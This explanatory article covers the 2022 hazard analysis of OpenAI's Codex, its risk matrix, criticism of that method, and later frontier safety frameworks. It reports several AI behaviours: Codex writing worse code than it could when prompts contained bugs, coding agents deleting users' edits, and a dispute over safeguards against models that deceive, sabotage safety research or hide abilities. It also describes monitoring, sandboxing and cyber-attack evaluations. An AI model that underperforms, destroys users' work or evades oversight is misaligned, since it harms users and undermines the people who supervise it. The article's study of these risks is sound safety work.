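# OpenAI's 2022 Hazard Analysis of Codex and the Case for System-Level Safety Engineering

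## Codex, hazard analysis and the origin of the paper

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* is a technical paper on the safety of Codex, a language model that the AI company OpenAI trained to write computer code. Heidy Khlaaf, Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage wrote it, and OpenAI published it on 25 July 2022. They adapted hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, to software whose abilities nobody yet understood well. The method came from the engineering of weapons and other safety-critical systems.

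The paper is still cited partly because of its lead author's later career. Khlaaf is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Her biography there describes the Codex framework as "a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but doesn't name any of those labs. Journalists who quote her criticism of AI companies also mention her time at OpenAI when introducing her.

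### What Codex was in 2021

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex in July 2021. The researchers started from GPT, OpenAI's family of models that predict the next piece of a text, and trained it further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A user typed what a short program should do, and Codex continued the text with code. To evaluate it, the researchers wrote 164 programming problems by hand and checked the model's answers with automatic tests. The largest version, with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one passing answer for about 70% of the problems.

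Most people used models derived from these research versions. GitHub Copilot, an assistant inside the code editor, suggested code as the programmer typed. OpenAI also offered Codex models through its API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive its output.

OpenAI has since reused the name Codex. Its 2026 job advertisement for a *Product Manager, Codex Security Controls and Partner Interfaces* refers to "Codex products" whose security depends on controlling code repositories, secrets, networks and high-impact actions. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted in 2025 that OpenAI had renamed Codex cloud as Codex web. Software that can act on a company's repositories has hazards that a model completing text does not, so the 2022 findings do not automatically apply to the later products.

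### Hazard, risk and control

In its lecture notes on system safety, MIT OpenCourseWare defines hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens" and gives the example of a pressurised metal tank that water enters through one valve and leaves through another. If the supply valve sticks open, the pressure can rise beyond what the steel can withstand. That overpressure is a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, even if it has not hurt anyone yet. If the tank bursts and kills a worker, engineers call the event an accident or, in military usage, a mishap.

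Risk combines severity, which is how bad the harm would be, with probability, which is how likely it is to happen. A burst that would kill someone but almost certainly won't happen may therefore rank no higher than a leak that scalds someone every few months.

A control is a measure that removes a hazard or lowers its risk, by making harm either less likely or less severe. A relief valve makes a pressure tank less likely to burst, while a blast wall reduces the number of people flying steel can reach if it does. Controls can fail, because valves corrode and people walk around walls. The risk that remains after engineers have installed their controls is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

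This vocabulary comes largely from the American military. The first edition of the US system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, dates from July 1969, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already defined hazard, hazard severity and hazard probability separately. The Codex analysis used a later edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which sets out an eight-step process. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risks, choose measures against them, reduce the risks and verify the reduction. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the programme manages it for as long as the system exists. Higher risks require more senior officials, from a programme manager for a medium risk to the service's acquisition executive for a high one.

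Khlaaf and colleagues took their probability levels from this edition but rewrote its grades of severity, because they thought the standard definitions could not cover the new harms of language models. They also broadened the idea of a hazard, counting discrimination as a harm alongside death and injury and including deliberate misuse, such as a hostile group using the model to help build a weapon. The military authors, by contrast, had added the word "unplanned" to their definition of a hazard to stress that mishaps are not normally intended, as Rodriguez (2012) explained in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard's definitions.

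According to Rodriguez, the 2012 edition dropped the term "residual risk" for two reasons. Defence policy since 2007 had required an official to accept a known risk before anyone faced it, whereas the old concept called for acceptance at only one point. The term had also encouraged engineers to "close" a hazard and stop looking for further improvements. "A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" kept the concept in its British form, under which residual risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. That principle weighs the safety gained from a control against the cost of installing it.

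The military standard, in its current text from September 2023, now requires engineers to assess hazards from AI and autonomy within the ordinary system-safety process, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

### Judging a component and judging a system

A tank's relief valve may open at exactly the right pressure in every bench test, but the tank can still burst if a maintenance crew shuts the pipe leading to the valve and forgets to reopen it. Testing the valve alone would not reveal this danger, because the danger comes from the layout of the pipes and the crew's routine rather than a faulty part.

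Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work both OpenAI papers cite, has developed a method for cases of this kind. Her *STPA Handbook* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a technique that looks for unsafe interactions between components as well as broken components. Her 2019 article *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* compares an STPA study of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter with the official risk assessment. The official assessment recorded a failure of the auxiliary power unit, which the helicopter needs to de-ice its rotor blades if it loses a generator. The STPA study found that de-icing could also be lost with a working auxiliary unit, if a main generator has stopped and the crew does not switch the auxiliary power on. The official assessment also gave loss of external communications a relatively low likelihood, although a communication breakdown between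 a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and fighter pilots had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994.

Leveson is the leading advocate of STPA and calls her own evidence on such assessments anecdotal, so these cases illustrate the difference between the two kinds of judgement but do not measure how much it matters. In her article, she also attacks the risk matrix, which military engineers use to rank hazards by severity and probability. She argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately when the software is new and the way people use it keeps changing. This objection applies to Codex with some force. Khlaaf and colleagues used a matrix anyway, but conceded that numerical estimates were not always possible for such a new system.

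For Codex, the component is the model. A score on 164 programming problems measures how often its code passes the tests. Whether a hurried programmer will notice the code that fails depends on the design of the editor, the programmer's experience, the documentation, and whether a colleague reviews the work before it is used. The military standard has separate tasks for the component and the system, called subsystem hazard analysis and system hazard analysis. Khlaaf and colleagues likened their approach to a preliminary system hazard analysis that also sorts and ranks hazards by subsystem, and their point of reference was the Codex API as accessed by users.

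### From the 2021 hazard section to the 2022 paper

The hazard analysis first appeared publicly in July 2021, a year before the 2022 paper, as the seventh section of a paper by Chen and colleagues. The section was titled "Broader Impacts and Hazard Analysis". All five people who wrote the 2022 paper are among the earlier paper's 58 authors.

The section begins with over-reliance: Codex may suggest code that looks right but does the wrong thing, and users, especially novices, may accept it. The next hazard is misalignment, which Chen and colleagues defined as a model being able to do what the user wants but doing something else. In their experiment, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. This gap grew with model size. They also found bias: Codex produced racist comments in response to some prompts,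 and the structure of its code could reflect stereotypes about gender, race or class.

Their other findings were milder. They thought the effect on programmers' jobs might be limited for now, since engineers spend only part of the day writing code. Codex could produce insecure code, but in their tests it did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. They also discussed the energy used in training and the legal position of a model trained on other people's work. A study had found that output matched the training data in fewer than 0.1% of cases. They called the analysis one milestone in what they hoped would be a larger effort across organisations.

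Khlaaf's background was unusual at an AI company. The AI Now Institute credits her with safety audits on systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, under standards such as IEC 61508, for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, and DO-178C, for aircraft software. Her doctorate, from University College London, was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. She worked at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, when Mesa (2019) interviewed her for *Leader spotlight* on GitHub's blog. She already knew some of her later co-authors, as she, Brundage and Krueger had all contributed to a 2020 report on how AI developers could make their claims verifiable.

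The 2021 OpenAI paper lists her affiliation as Zipline, a drone company in South San Francisco, and the 2022 paper lists only "UK", but both state in a footnote that she did the work while at OpenAI. She was a senior systems safety engineer there from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the introduction to a podcast interview reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *How AI Safety Took a Backseat to Military Money*. The description of her as "a former OpenAI safety engineer" in a September 2026 item in the institute's *Related Press* is therefore accurate. She had left before either paper came out. According to her biography, she led the Codex safety evaluation, but this is harder to confirm from OpenAI's side. The 2022 paper lists her first and marks her and Mishkin as primary authors.

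Brundage, the best known of the others, became OpenAI's head of policy research and left in October 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. He too became a critic, accusing the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety (Fortune, 2025).

Khlaaf's dates at OpenAI suggest that much of the research behind the 2022 paper was finished about a year before publication. Khlaaf and colleagues kept revising the text after that, since they cite work from late 2021. They mainly added the method to the 2021 section, in which Chen and colleagues had given their conclusions in prose and had not shown how OpenAI ranked the hazards. The 2022 paper supplied six groups of hazard sources, definitions of four kinds of loss, a scoring scheme with rules for what to do at each score, and a long list of possible controls.

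They also began the analysis with the evaluation of Codex's programming ability, which Chen and colleagues had put in an appendix. They admitted that testing a model before assessing its risks might seem backwards. They explained that a traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers already know what a system can do and how it tends to fail, and nobody knew this about language models that write code. For lack of space, they printed only three worked examples, in simplified form, from the full list of hazards they had found.

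## How the paper assessed Codex: capability tests, risk scores and controls

To assess Codex, Khlaaf and colleagues tested what it could do, used the results to score its hazards, and listed controls that might lower the scores.

### Testing what Codex could do

The capability tests came first because the likelihood of many harms depended on whether Codex could write the code involved. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that existing measures were of little help because they were based only on the code. For example, McCabe cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. It is a rough guide to bugs, since more paths give a programmer more chances to make mistakes. But clumsy code for an easy request can have more paths than neat code for a difficult one, so Khlaaf and colleagues decided to grade the difficulty of the request instead.

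A request can be hard because it is abstract. "Sort this list of numbers" leaves little to decide, but a set of requirements for an aircraft leaves the programmer to work out which parts the software needs and how they fit together. A request can also be hard because of what the program must keep track of while it runs. For this second kind of difficulty, the researchers borrowed attributes from formal specification, in which engineers state mathematically what a critical program must do. For example, a program may have to handle several variables that depend on one another, or coordinate processes that run at the same time.

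Codex did fairly well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, even when the request was short. It could follow a simple rule such as never dividing by zero, but it failed on more complex rules unless the problem was a common exercise. It wrote no correct code for tasks in which concurrent processes had to take fair turns or stay synchronised. It worked best inside a single function or module, struggled to design anything that spanned several, and could not handle requirements for a whole aircraft.

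Two results were more worrying for safety. Codex sometimes wrote small helper functions, which the researchers thought might be an early sign that it could combine functions into larger systems. It also produced usable standard code for machine-learning models. The researchers later listed faster model building as a hazard because it could make disinformation, deepfakes and surveillance cheaper.

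Some of the failures may have been due more to the training data than to the difficulty of the tasks. Codex's training data was mainly Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby, while programmers usually write concurrent systems and cryptography in languages such as C. Changing one important word in a request also often turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Khlaaf and colleagues give little evidence for these findings. They mention a set of preliminary benchmarks but publish neither the test set nor the pass rates. "Struggles" could therefore mean one success in three attempts or one in fifty, and an outsider could not repeat the tests on a later model to see whether it had improved. In a December 2022 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Khlaaf acknowledged that both the evaluation and the risk assessment needed an expert to interpret and classify the model's outputs by hand.

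In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues took 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character, and asked Codex to write programs that chained them together. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly 2 to 3. At that rate, adding four operations would leave between a sixteenth and an eighty-first of the original pass rate. By contrast, a human programmer who can chain two such operations should be able to chain ten.

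The paper also includes an example with four variables that Codex got wrong. Codex was asked to add 3 to one number, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. It left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. This is a single example, but it fits the later finding that Codex began to have trouble at four variables.

### Severity, probability and the hazard risk index

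For the second step, Khlaaf and colleagues looked for hazards in six places:

- applications, such as health, employment or safety-critical systems
- alignment, by which they meant how far the model's behaviour matches the user's intentions
- system design and implementation, including the interface and the documentation
- regulatory and legal oversight, including copyright and export control
- defence and security
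- economic and environmental impacts

Only alignment is chiefly about the model's own behaviour. Most of the other sources direct attention to the product, its users or the law.

The paper then defined four kinds of loss. The first, direct harm, covers physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and infringements of human rights. The second is incitement, manipulation or radicalisation, where the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others. The third, discriminatory harm, includes invisible bias in the screening of loan or job applicants. The fourth, consequential error, is a mistaken belief or judgement that makes someone's life worse, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating would not count.

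These losses feed into four severity categories:

| Category | Name | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophic | Death; permanent total disability; direct harm; loss of the system; significant environmental damage that cannot be undone |
| 2 | Critical | Permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; significant but reversible environmental damage |
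| 3 | Major | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people; moderate, reversible environmental damage |
| 4 | Minor | Injury or consequential error without long-term harm; minimal environmental damage |

The catastrophic category includes "direct harm", which is defined to include abusive text that makes one person suffer. Read literally, this could rank an insult with a death. Category 2, "critical", mentions hospitalization because it was adapted from a military definition that covered injuries and occupational illness. It is unclear whether discriminatory harm must also put people in hospital to count as critical. The researchers apparently thought not, since they gave a 2 to code that misgenders people.

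Probability has five levels: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). They come from MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 military standard that defines each level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. An event that is "occasional" for one helicopter will happen several times across the fleet. Khlaaf and colleagues did not specify which definition they meant. The difference is large for Codex, because a bug that one programmer encounters once a year would occur constantly across all its users.

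Joining the two gives the hazard risk index. A critical and probable hazard scores 2B, for example. There are twenty possible scores, in four bands:

| Decision | Scores in the band |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: upper management decides whether to accept the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
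| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The Codex risk bands match an example in an older edition of the standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993). The 2012 edition has a different matrix. In the 1993 example, the "managing activity", usually the government body buying the equipment, made the decision on an undesirable risk. In the Codex version, upper management decides, presumably at the company selling the product. The Codex rule is stricter in one respect, because it includes an instruction to stop operations that the 1993 example lacks.

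### The three worked hazards

The first hazard printed in the paper is that Codex might help hostile states or groups build weapons or aerospace systems. In this scenario, someone gives Codex a high-level specification, Codex writes some of the functions, and people eventually die. Khlaaf and colleagues scored this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only narrow and tightly specified tasks. They proposed limiting the rate of requests and restricting the generation of nested and helper functions. With these controls the score became 3E. Both scores are in the band "Acceptable with management review", so the controls did not change the formal decision.

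It is odd that the severity number changed and the probability letter did not. A rate limit makes it slower and more awkward to get a large program out of Codex, which should make the harm less likely, but if someone builds the weapon anyway, it kills just as many people. In 1993 the Department of Defense defined severity by the worst credible mishap that a hazard could cause, and a cap on requests hardly changes that. Perhaps the researchers meant that Codex would contribute less to the weapon, but they didn't explain the change. Their scale may also have left them no other way to show an improvement, because E was already its lowest probability level. They had left out the military standard's level F, which is for hazards that engineers have eliminated.

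The second hazard is biased code. A programmer might use Codex to write software that classifies people by gender, and Codex might assume there are only two genders. This hazard scored 2B, which is "Unacceptable". The proposed controls were usage policies, blocked completions, documentation and more careful selection of training data, and they brought the score to 2C. The researchers noted that the distribution of harm was critical because the harm could fall mainly on marginalised groups. The index has no symbol for distribution, so two hazards with the same score may distribute harm very differently.

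The third hazard is buggy code. A programmer using Copilot enters a prompt that contains a bug, and Copilot adds further defects that leave the finished software insecure. Its risk score also fell from 2B to 2C with the help of code-analysis tools, targeted training and documentation.

A score of 2C is still "Undesirable", and a senior manager must decide whether to accept the risk. Khlaaf and colleagues did not record whether anyone at OpenAI made that decision for either hazard, or why.

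### Rescoring the weapons hazard

The E rating for the first hazard depended on Codex's limits. Khlaaf and colleagues expected those limits to change and warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. Coding models of 2026 have passed them. For example, OpenAI's later Codex products can work on a company's repositories.

The reason for the E has therefore gone, but it is less obvious which letter should replace it. Being able to write the software for a weapon is only part of building one. A hostile group also needs materials, engineers and somewhere to test, and a company may have added controls that did not exist in 2021. The example figures in the 1993 standard give some sense of scale. "Improbable" means a chance below one in a million, "remote" runs from there up to one in a thousand, and "occasional" from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Nobody has data that would place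 this hazard on such a scale, so the following scores are only an illustration:

| Probability | With severity 1 | With severity 3, as after the 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| E, improbable | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| D, remote | 1D: undesirable | 3D: acceptable with management review |
| C, occasional | 1C: unacceptable | 3C: undesirable |

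One step up in probability moves the hazard from a routine review to a decision by upper management, and a second step would require the company to stop operations. The unexplained drop in severity matters much more now than it did in 2022. It had no effect on the decision when the probability was rated E, but at C it determines whether the company must stop or a manager can accept the risk.

### Controls and their unknown effect

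Khlaaf and colleagues divided their controls into those that developers could apply at once and those that needed further research or long investment. The immediate ones mostly concerned the product around the model. Developers were to use rate limits as a primary tool until they were confident that they had dealt with the hazards, even if this held back legitimate customers. Filters would block toxic output. The interface could highlight generated code, or pause between suggestions, to keep programmers from "falling asleep at the wheel". It could also hold back a sensitive completion until the user's intention was clear, since completing "f" as "female" is presumptuous but completing "fem" that way is more reasonable. Documentation should tell users how much expertise they need to spot a wrong answer.

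The long-term measures include changes to the model itself. Developers could redesign the model so that its output follows the grammar of the programming language, which would make the code easier to check automatically. They could remove from the training data the software libraries that make surveillance or deepfakes easier to build, and train classifiers to recognise malicious requests. The list also includes rewards for people who report bias and research into the effect on jobs.

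As one immediate control, the researchers suggested using formal verification to catch unsafe completions, but they noted that it would not work for dynamically typed languages, which determine the type of each value only as the program runs. This was a serious gap because Codex's main training languages included Python, JavaScript and Ruby, which are all dynamically typed.

The paper did not rank the controls. MIL-STD-882E ranks them from design changes that remove the hazard down to signs, procedures and training, and it advises against relying on those last measures alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Documentation and usage policies belong near the bottom of that order, but Khlaaf and colleagues always combined them with stronger controls in their worked examples.

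Instead of a ranking, the paper recommended the British principle of keeping residual risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British law is stricter than the simple weighing of benefits against costs that the paper described. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, an owner may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, quotes the judgment in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"*. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis therefore expects a company to adopt a control even if it costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth.

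Both versions of the test require some idea of how much risk a control removes. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that this was "still an open question" and that someone would have to evaluate the controls over time to find the new scores, but they asserted that the controls would reduce even the highest risks. The 3E and the two 2Cs are therefore best read as targets. The worked examples include ways to check them, through red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), human evaluation and repeated capability tests, but the paper contains no results from such checks.

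### Leveson's criticism of the risk matrix

Khlaaf and colleagues cite Leveson's 2019 text *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix: Part 1* when they describe their search for risk factors, but they do not discuss her case against the matrix. In a journal article the same year, Leveson wrote that she knew of no scientific evaluation of whether risk matrices give accurate results. She also objects that nobody can predict likelihood for new systems, and raises several other objections that apply to Codex.

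People tend to judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily imagine how it would happen. They then overlook potentially catastrophic events with a low estimated frequency, even though that estimate is the weakest part of the score. Weapons, rated 1E, are a hazard of this type. A matrix also rates each event separately. A subtle bug, a tired programmer and a missing code review may each look tolerable, but together they can put a serious flaw into a hospital's software. People also interpret the categories differently, which is plausible given that the scale lists "direct harm" beside death.

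Leveson's most striking case is a single accident involving a naval vessel with a software-heavy positioning system. By her account, the vessel's operators relied on the official risk assessment and ignored a study that used STPA, the method she invented. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, in a way that sounded to her like one of the study's scenarios.

She would keep the matrix but replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. A hazard that designers can eliminate would get the best rating, and one that only training and procedures can address would get the worst. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that she supervised, turns this idea into an alternative to the military matrix. Khlaaf and colleagues did not know how strong the controls were, so this method would not have fixed the Codex scores. But it would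 have made them include that uncertainty in the score itself, where a manager would have seen it.

Under the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers also cannot assess software by severity and probability alone, because past data are a poor guide to how often a particular piece of software will fail. Instead, they combine severity with the software's degree of control over the hardware, and use the result to decide how thoroughly to analyse and test the software. Khlaaf and colleagues did not adopt this part of the standard, so their index does not distinguish between a model that suggests code to a person and one that runs the code itself.

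There is still a reasonable case for the matrix. *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix* (Yoo and Gregorian, 2021) begins its argument for improving the matrix by noting how widespread it is. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it as a quick way to find the most significant issues, explain them to non-specialists and decide which managers should review them. The guidance adds that a matrix is good for comparing risks within one system but poor at measuring absolute risk. It also warns that experts who know where the bands lie may choose lower estimates to avoid scrutiny from management.

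Khlaaf and colleagues used their scores partly to compare hazards and see which were worth controlling. The result was sensible for that purpose, because in 2021 biased and buggy code deserved more attention than the risk of someone building weapons with a model that lost track of four variables. They also printed their reason for the E next to the score, so readers can tell when that reason no longer holds. The rule about stopping operations is harder to defend because it depends on the absolute level of risk, and they had neither the pass rates nor the data on controls to establish that.

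## What the paper is cited for in later criticism of AI companies

According to the AI Now Institute's biography of Heidy Khlaaf, the Codex framework is "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs". This could mean that AI companies cite the paper, that they use its method of scoring hazards, or only that they also test what a model can do before judging its risk. Only the last, loosest meaning has much support.

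### The "de facto methodology" claim

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. It quotes passages from nine of the frameworks to show how companies decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and none of those passages mentions the Codex paper. However, short policy excerpts seldom contain citations. Citations are more likely to appear in a system card, the report a company publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the numbered references in the chapters on the model's capabilities and on cyber threats are to two outside test sets, not to the company's earlier work on Codex. These sources therefore do not show that companies cite the paper, and a citation would prove little, since a company can cite a paper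 without using its method.

The frameworks also show little sign of the paper's scoring. METR found nine elements that recur across them, such as protecting a model against theft and setting conditions for halting its development, but none is a score that combines severity and probability. Most of the companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Google DeepMind comes closest to the paper's scoring, because one of its thresholds refers to "expected harm at severe scale", which covers both likelihood and severity.

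Most companies also cover fewer kinds of harm than the 2022 paper did. The threats METR found most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The closest matches to biased and buggy code, the two hazards that scored 2B in 2022, are in the frameworks of two companies that METR singles out as unusual. Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale. Neither company is among the nine with capability thresholds.

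The general order of work best supports the claim. Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex before scoring its hazards, and most companies now test a model before deciding which safeguards it needs. Even this match is rough, because OpenAI now starts with a threat model, a description of how severe harm could occur, and uses it to decide which capabilities to test for, which reverses the 2022 order. It is also unclear whether the paper influenced anyone. It came out more than a year before the first of these frameworks, which appeared in September 2023, but METR traces the idea to its own work that year.

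### GPT-5.3-Codex under OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI's practice has changed a lot since the 2022 method, as shown by its February 2026 assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The model is a coding agent that can run commands, edit files and keep working on a long task while the user redirects it.

| | Codex, 2022 paper | GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
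| Range of harms | Six sources of hazard, including bias, legal problems and economic effects | Three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement. Separate tests for disallowed content and destructive actions |
| Probability | A letter from A to E | No published estimate; a capability level, such as "High" |
| Decision rule | The score determines whether to stop, consult management or proceed | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release |
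| Controls | Mainly rate limits, filters, usage policies and documentation | Mainly a sandbox, training to refuse, monitoring and identity checks |

In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI tested for this with three sets of exercises. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model had to exploit a flaw to retrieve hidden text. In CVE-Bench, it had to find and exploit weaknesses in web applications, and it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In Cyber Range, it had to carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish, and it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. A scenario counted as complete if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so this result shows what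 the model can do at its best, not how reliably it can do it.

OpenAI considered success in all three sets necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack. Irregular, an outside security company, measured an average success rate of 86% on simulated network attacks, but the model solved none of the challenges in another set of multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* had placed the previous model below High, but OpenAI treated the new one as High because it could not rule that level out.

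This is an improvement on the 2022 paper in one respect. OpenAI published its test results, which Khlaaf and colleagues had not done, and responded to doubt by adding safeguards. But it did not publish an estimate of how likely serious harm was before or after those safeguards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient based on a report that OpenAI released only in summary. The 2022 matrix had serious faults, but outsiders could see which scores required the company to stop.

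The two assessments are most alike in their controls. Khlaaf and colleagues suggested watching for unusual volumes of use and studying how customers used the API, and OpenAI now does something similar on a larger scale. It monitors conversations in two stages, tracks risky behaviour by each account, and sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model. People who often use the more dangerous cyber functions must verify their identity. The agent also works inside a sandbox, which by default blocks network access and lets it edit files only in the current project. Users can relax these limits, so the product's safety still depends partly on their choices.

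One passage of the system card closely resembles a row of the 2022 hazard table. An instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete work the user wanted to keep. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving them alone, and wrote a new test to measure the effect. The passage covers the hazard, its trigger, the control and the test of that control, but has no risk score.

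The release soon led to a legal dispute over California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to the group, the High cybersecurity rating meant that OpenAI had to add safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have done so before the release.

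OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it needed these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

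Whoever is right about the law, OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it acted as if the model did. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it relied on proxies and concluded that the model lacked that capability. The 2022 matrix would not necessarily have prevented this inconsistency, since someone still has to choose the probability letter when the evidence is missing.

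### Khlaaf's case for assessing a defined use

Khlaaf's objection to testing models in general terms goes back to her time at Trail of Bits, a security company where she was engineering director of the AI assurance team. The company announced its AI risk-assessment practice in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023). The same month, Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI researchers had confused safety with alignment. Alignment, or making a system do what people intend, is a matter of meeting requirements, while safety means preventing harm, including harm from a system that works as intended. For example, a program that ranks job applicants just as the employer asked can still shut out people who deserved an interview.

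Khlaaf took her remedy from automated driving, where engineers define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a vehicle can work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no test for vehicles in general. Khlaaf concluded that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without first saying what it is for, because it has too many possible uses, and therefore too many risks.

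Assessors using her method assess each intended use separately. They consider how the application interacts with its users, how harm could occur, the legally protected characteristics of the people affected, and the organisation's assets. In one example, which she scored 2B, a skin-cancer classifier trained on data that underrepresents some groups may mistake a cancer for something benign in a patient with non-white skin.

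Khlaaf took the 2022 paper's losses, severity categories and risk index as the starting point for this work, but she called its sources of hazard "too general" for a systematic search and said the paper did not make clear how to apply the method across many applications. She also removed the confusing reference to hospitalization from the "critical" category, but kept direct harm alongside death in the "catastrophic" category.

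Khlaaf's method is demanding. Her basic lists contain 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 combinations before an assessor considers users, routes or assets. A hospital buying a classifier could leave out most of these, but a company selling one coding agent to millions of programmers could not, and it would have strong reasons to prefer a few tests of the model. Khlaaf could reply that if a product has too many uses to assess, nobody has established that it is safe.

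### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Even a careful assessment of a defined use does not settle how much risk is acceptable. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked whether AI accountability practices could have any effect without enforceable risk thresholds. Trail of Bits answered that they could, but only by assessing claims that developers had already specified. An auditor can therefore confirm a developer's modest claims without showing that the product is safe enough.

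Khlaaf developed this point in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written in April 2025 with Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute. They argue that a society has to decide how much harm it will tolerate for a given benefit before engineers can show that a system is acceptably safe. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and he saw experts deciding what risk others should bear as a sign of an autocratic society.

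Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Engineers also use numerical targets for individual safety functions. Under the strictest of the four levels Khlaaf and West describe, a function such as an emergency shutdown may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without its rigour. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. It must show that the system meets a target derived from an agreed threshold. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to set the target. They also criticise companies for promising that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without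 saying what that means or what probability they would accept. Armed forces that buy such a model may see the familiar terms and assume that it meets the standards those terms usually imply.

These critics worry most about military use. According to reporting they cite, the Israeli military estimated the number of civilians in an area with an algorithm that used mobile-phone data but did not account for phones without power or children without phones. A commander would not have learned this from a good score on a general benchmark.

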